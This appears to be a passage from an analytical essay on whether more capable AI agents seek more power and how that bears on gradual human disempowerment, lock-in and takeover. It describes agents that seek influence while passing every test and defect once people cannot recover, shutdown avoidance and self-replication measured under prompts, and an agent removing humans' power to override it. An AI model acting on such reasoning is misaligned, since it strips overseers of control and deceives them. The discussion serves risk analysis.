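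Patience and love of power are also different traits, so an agent that wants power as an end won't necessarily be good at accumulating it. A commenter on Berglas's post compared a paperclip maximiser that values one paperclip today as much as two in a hundred years with a power-seeker that values a 25% chance of ultimate power today as much as a 50% chance tomorrow. If they start together, the paperclip maximiser will tend to win because it can wait much longer for its reward.

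The "for now" reply is weak because the waiting may never end. Shulman's colonists eventually run out of galaxies, but a market for AI agents has no such end point. An agent that starts spending on its final goal while its rivals are still accumulating will lose ground to them, and one that keeps putting it off behaves like an agent whose only goal is to accumulate. Its final goal survives the competition but has no effect unless the competition eases.

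A commenter on the 2026 essay questioned whether intelligence would win, since ants are enormously successful without much of it. The commenter suggested that small programs that copy themselves using almost no resources, mutate quickly and take useful parts from competitors might overwhelm clever agents by being fast, numerous and varied. Someone, apparently the essay's author, replied that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that if they were, people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt.

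This objection directly challenges the selection claim about which trait selection favours. It gives no reason to expect a particular complex goal to survive, since a simple replicator may have nothing that deserves to be called a final goal. In the invented population, weak agents multiply by only 1.1 each round, but they would outgrow even the most power-seeking type if they went through eleven rounds for every one that the capable agents completed. Weak agents behave the same whether they have goal A or goal B, so the population would then return to an even split between the two goals, even under partial convergence.

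The most serious reply is that a goal that would lose a long competition can still win if its holder eliminates its rivals early and then prevents new ones from arising. The 2026 essay calls this "the real crux" and responds that controlling everything remains hard, because the winner must keep repairing itself, policing its descendants and preparing for threats it can't foresee. Berglas makes the related point that parts of a single system could start competing with one another.

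These are reasons to think that lock-in is difficult, but they don't show that the winner would have to give up its goal. An agent can use a great deal of intelligence to guard a world full of paperclips, and without rivals it can keep a goal that wastes resources. The remaining risk is that its goal will drift, but better copying and checking might keep that risk very small.

With lock-in, the goal that survives depends on the mix of goals when competition ends. If an agent picked at random in the partial version takes over after the first round, the probability that it has goal A is 47%. After the tenth round, the probability is about 16%. But a takeover is itself an act of power-seeking, so the winner is unlikely to be random. If each agent's chance of taking over is proportional to its power-seeking, the probability that the winner has goal A is only 25% after the first round. Stopping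 the competition early would therefore do much more to protect a goal that restrains power-seeking if someone other than the agents stopped it.

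## Can arguments about gradual erosion rely on this correlation?

The most developed argument for gradual erosion doesn't need a correlation between capability and power-seeking, because people could lose influence to AI agents that never seek it. Another well-known argument relies on agents that seek influence, and the correlation would help explain how such agents arise. An argument based on the correlation itself has to show much more than that the correlation exists.

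### Losing influence to agents that seek none

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests largely because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so firms need people both as workers and as customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI did most of this work, people could still vote and choose what to buy, but they would lose the influence that comes from being needed. The nearest precedent is the rentier state, which is funded by oil or similar income and has less reason to listen to its citizens because it hardly taxes them.

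Competition is supposed to drive the change. Suppose two firms start at the same size, and people control 80% of the spending in the first and 20% in the second. The first grows by 5% a year, and the second, which delegates more to AI agents, grows by 10%. People control half of the combined spending at the start but only 37% after 20 years, because selection among firms has favored delegation. Neither firm has changed its policy, and no agent in either has sought any power.

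Kulveit and colleagues say that the loss could happen "without any coordinated power-seeking", and even without AI systems that act as agents. Each system could follow its instructions correctly throughout. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents.

The power-seeking in the argument about gradual erosion comes mostly from human institutions. Companies lobby against regulation to protect their profits, and in the more extreme scenarios, states that no longer need their citizens pursue their own persistence and power. Capable AI makes this worse by letting institutions follow their bad incentives further. A few passages suggest that AI systems might come to own themselves, or exploit people for goals useful to the systems, but the main argument doesn't depend on those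 passages.

In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, co-author David Duvenaud went further, saying he expects evolutionary pressure to favour "locust-like" beings that want growth for its own sake. This claim is about direct selection for power-seeking and would need its own evidence. His account of why states have treated people well, that "life can only get so bad when you're needed", doesn't depend on this claim.

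### Agents that pass every test

Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes two scenarios, only one of which involves power-seeking. In the other, "You get what you measure", AI makes it much easier to pursue goals people can measure, such as reducing reported crime, than goals they can't, such as preventing crime. Police forces suppress complaints, and companies manipulate their customers. People keep correcting the measures until the system becomes too complicated for them to correct. This could happen with agents that care only about their assigned measure.

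The other story starts with training, in which developers search through a huge number of possible ways for a system to behave and keep those that score well. A system that seeks influence will also score well, because it has to in order to be deployed. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. He worries that many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. He is somewhat reassured that training modifies systems gradually, so a system might learn roughly the right goal before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. Overall, he finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

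He also thinks it would be hard to remove, because rewarding systems that seem nice makes seeming nice the best way to gain influence. The systems that do this best would become more common, like the covert offenders in the earlier example.

Christiano's story needs only a weak form of the correlation. Influence-seeking has to become worthwhile at some level of capability above today's systems, but the story would still hold if the share of influence-seekers stayed constant beyond that level. The story is also hard to test, because influence-seeking agents behave well for as long as people can punish them. Tests of behaviour could therefore find no correlation, or a negative one, even if Christiano were right.

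### What an argument from the correlation would need

A simpler argument runs straight from the correlation: capable agents seek more power, people keep adopting capable agents, so human values lose influence. For the conclusion to follow, five things have to be true:

- The correlation holds when each agent counts in proportion to its influence.
- It persists from one generation of agents to the next.
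- The people who choose among agents don't remove it.
- The extra power-seeking works against human values.
- The effect is large beside other pressures on human influence.

Weighting models by their influence can reverse the correlation between capability and power-seeking. Suppose three models have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 and power-seeking of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. If each counts equally, the correlation is 0.5. But if the two weaker models are cheap and each has 45% of all AI influence, the weighted correlation is about −0.05. The workplace tests of ten models gave every model the same number of runs, so they don't show what the weighted correlation would be. Usage alone would also be a poor weight, because a model that advises a finance ministry has more influence than one that writes product descriptions, even if both are used equally. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share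 of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the amount of money these systems spend without supervision. Those figures could serve as weights if they were recorded for each model.

How far power-seeking builds up over generations depends on how much of the increase survives retraining. Suppose selection adds 5 percentage points to average power-seeking in each generation, and retraining then removes half of the accumulated increase. The total increase levels off at 5 points. If retraining removes only a tenth, it levels off at 45 points.

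Instrumental convergence gives the erosion argument some support. Developers may be able to train out a habit that a model inherited, but if any capable agent in the same situation would conclude that it should seek power, power-seeking can reappear in a model they trained from scratch. This applies only if the new model is in that same situation.

### The objection from reversibility

An instrumental goal depends on the goal it serves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* describes reasons for ends as "transmitting" to the means. John Wentworth and David Lorell's 2025 essay *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing Than Terminal Goals* gives the example of a baker who cares only about making a chocolate cake. The baker wants cocoa powder only to the extent that it helps make the cake. If the baker had a full tin, there would be no reason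 to get more.

People can therefore change an agent's instrumental disposition by changing the circumstances. In the earlier server example, an agent whose attempts succeed with probability 0.8 tries to take the servers, because trying raises its chance of completing the task from 0.60 to 0.72. The table shows the effects of three changes, none of which alters the agent's final goal.

| What people change | Chance of completing the task if the agent tries | Chance if it doesn't | Does it try? |
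|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.72 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Better guards cut successful attempts to 60% | 0.54 | 0.60 | No |
| Extra servers raise the chance to only 0.7 instead of 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.60 | No |
| The owner supplies enough servers openly | 0.72 | 0.90 | No |

If capable agents are better at working out what their situation rewards, they should also respond more reliably when the rules change. A correlation measured under one set of rules would then be weak evidence of the correlation under the next.

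Tests of models give this objection some support. Models in the workplace tests largely stopped taking shortcuts that no longer helped. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026), a short addition to the prompt had a very large effect on behaviour such as self-replication and shutdown avoidance. One Qwen3 model's measured rate was 81.69% with an addition that encouraged such behaviour and 2.82% with one that discouraged it. With the discouraging addition, larger aligned models had lower rates than smaller ones.

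These figures compare the model's behaviour under two opposite instructions, so they don't show how often it would behave this way without either instruction. A model that avoids shutdown when the prompt encourages it to may just be following instructions. An attacker can use the same responsiveness to trigger the behaviour.

The main reply to the objection is that capable agents may come to shape the incentives themselves. Every change in the table requires someone who controls the guards, the servers or the task. Christiano argues that efforts to suppress influence-seeking work only while those doing the suppressing can outthink the influence-seekers. If AI systems become more sophisticated than people, people will have to automate the suppression, and the automated version could contain influence-seekers too.

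Good behaviour is as reversible as bad behaviour. In the table, an agent that faces good guards leaves the servers alone. If the owner later hands the guarding to other agents and attempts succeed 80% of the time again, the agent will try. Christiano expects something similar across a whole society. He describes influence-seekers that make themselves useful while people could still recover from a mass failure of automated systems, then stop cooperating once recovery is impossible, even though their final goals haven't changed.

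People can also lose control of incentives without any agent intending it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from automation to spend some of those profits influencing policy and public opinion, which would make it harder to change the rules these companies operate under.

The disagreement is therefore about whether people keep the ability to change the incentives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and permanently lack any realistic way to restore it. The objection is strong for now, since developers and customers can rewrite prompts, withdraw permissions and stop using models. It will weaken if agents take over the monitoring, or if they come to value something as a final goal that they first pursued as a means, since new incentives wouldn't remove that goal.

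### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for counting only the feedback that makes things worse. He thinks they depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas, judging by history, people would organise, resist and fight over the technology. He borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland: a technology opens a door, but people decide whether to walk through it.

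The criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss protest, regulation and even revolution, though mainly to explain why each would become less effective. AI could help a state predict and prevent unrest, and countries that gave up the economic benefits of AI to protect human influence could fall behind those that didn't. Jedlička is right that this leaves open how much people would do before their options narrowed.

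Resistance could affect erosion and the correlation differently. A campaign against automation might slow the handover of work and decisions without making capable agents any less inclined to seek power. Customers might instead keep adopting AI just as quickly but refuse any agent that oversteps its limits. Together with selection by developers, that could remove the correlation, but people would still lose influence in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe.

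### The objection from benefit

More power-seeking doesn't necessarily mean less human value, because an agent that serves human goals also has reason to gather resources. An agent that wants to cure a disease, for example, needs laboratories and compute. If agents with good goals and agents with bad goals seek power equally, the correlation between capability and power-seeking doesn't give the bad ones an advantage.

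The nature of instrumental goals is also somewhat reassuring. A baker who wants a cake has to fetch the cocoa without wrecking the oven. Similarly, an agent that wants people to flourish has reason not to damage what they need to do so.

People could even gain if agents acquired most of the world's resources. Suppose people hold 60 units of resources and agents hold 40. Each unit that people hold produces one unit of benefit for them. Agents are twice as productive, and they use 90% of what they hold in ways that people would want. The total benefit to people is 132 units. If agents' holdings rise to 70 and people's fall to 30, the benefit rises to 156.

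But in the same example, people's share of the resources has halved. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment: people might be richer than ever while losing the ability to direct the economy towards ends they choose. They compare it to many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence over the states around them. The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three routes to disempowerment, which *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises. AI systems might exercise power over people (domination), undermine people's ability to get what they want (incapacitation), or play the key role in deciding humanity's future (disenfranchisement). Well-meaning agents could disenfranchise all of humanity without incapacitating anyone.

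*The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the stronger claim that an agent with a correctly specified goal of human welfare would still be drawn to capture people's power to override it. This might happen if, for example, people override 10 of the agent's decisions, each worth one unit of welfare, and are right in 3 cases. Removing the override would gain 7 units and lose 3, so an agent that counts only welfare would remove it.

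An agent whose goal also included people's wish to decide for themselves would have to count that loss, and it would leave the override alone if the loss came to more than 4 units. Many people would say that a goal without this wish isn't correctly specified. That would be a good answer if developers knew how to include the wish in an agent's goal and how to weigh it against everything else people want.

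Wiblin raised a related objection with Duvenaud, that if people own all the AIs, they will receive the profits and end up richer and in a sense more powerful than ever. Duvenaud replied that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. He conceded that he had no decisive argument against people collecting a small income from the machine economy forever, but he worried that they would be very vulnerable because they would depend on a system they neither understood nor ran.

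The benefit objection is strongest if erosion means that human values lose influence, since agents can act on those values even when people no longer make the decisions. The objection is much weaker over long periods, because people change their minds about what they value and discover that they misdescribed it. Agents that hold most of the resources will respond to those changes only if they choose to or if someone can still make them.

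### How much would power-seeking add?

No study has measured how much influence people lose to AI power-seeking compared with how much they give away. They could easily give away more. Suppose people delegate 5% of their remaining decisions each year. After 20 years, they would make 36% of the decisions they started with. If power-seeking agents also took 0.5% of the remaining decisions each year, people would make 32%. If the agents took 0.5% each year and people delegated nothing, people would still make 90%.

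Power-seeking could matter more when people try to reverse the process. Agents that don't care about keeping control would hand back whatever people asked for, while agents that resisted might keep much of it. Power-seeking could then be the main reason the loss was permanent, even if it had added only four points to the loss.

Kulveit and colleagues also give reasons, other than power-seeking, why people might struggle to take decisions back from AI. People may have stopped learning the skills they would need, and a country that took decisions back might lose out to one that didn't. Where these obstacles are severe, it makes little difference whether the agents would resist. The correlation would add most to an erosion argument if people still had the skills and could withstand the competition, but the agents' resistance stood in their way.
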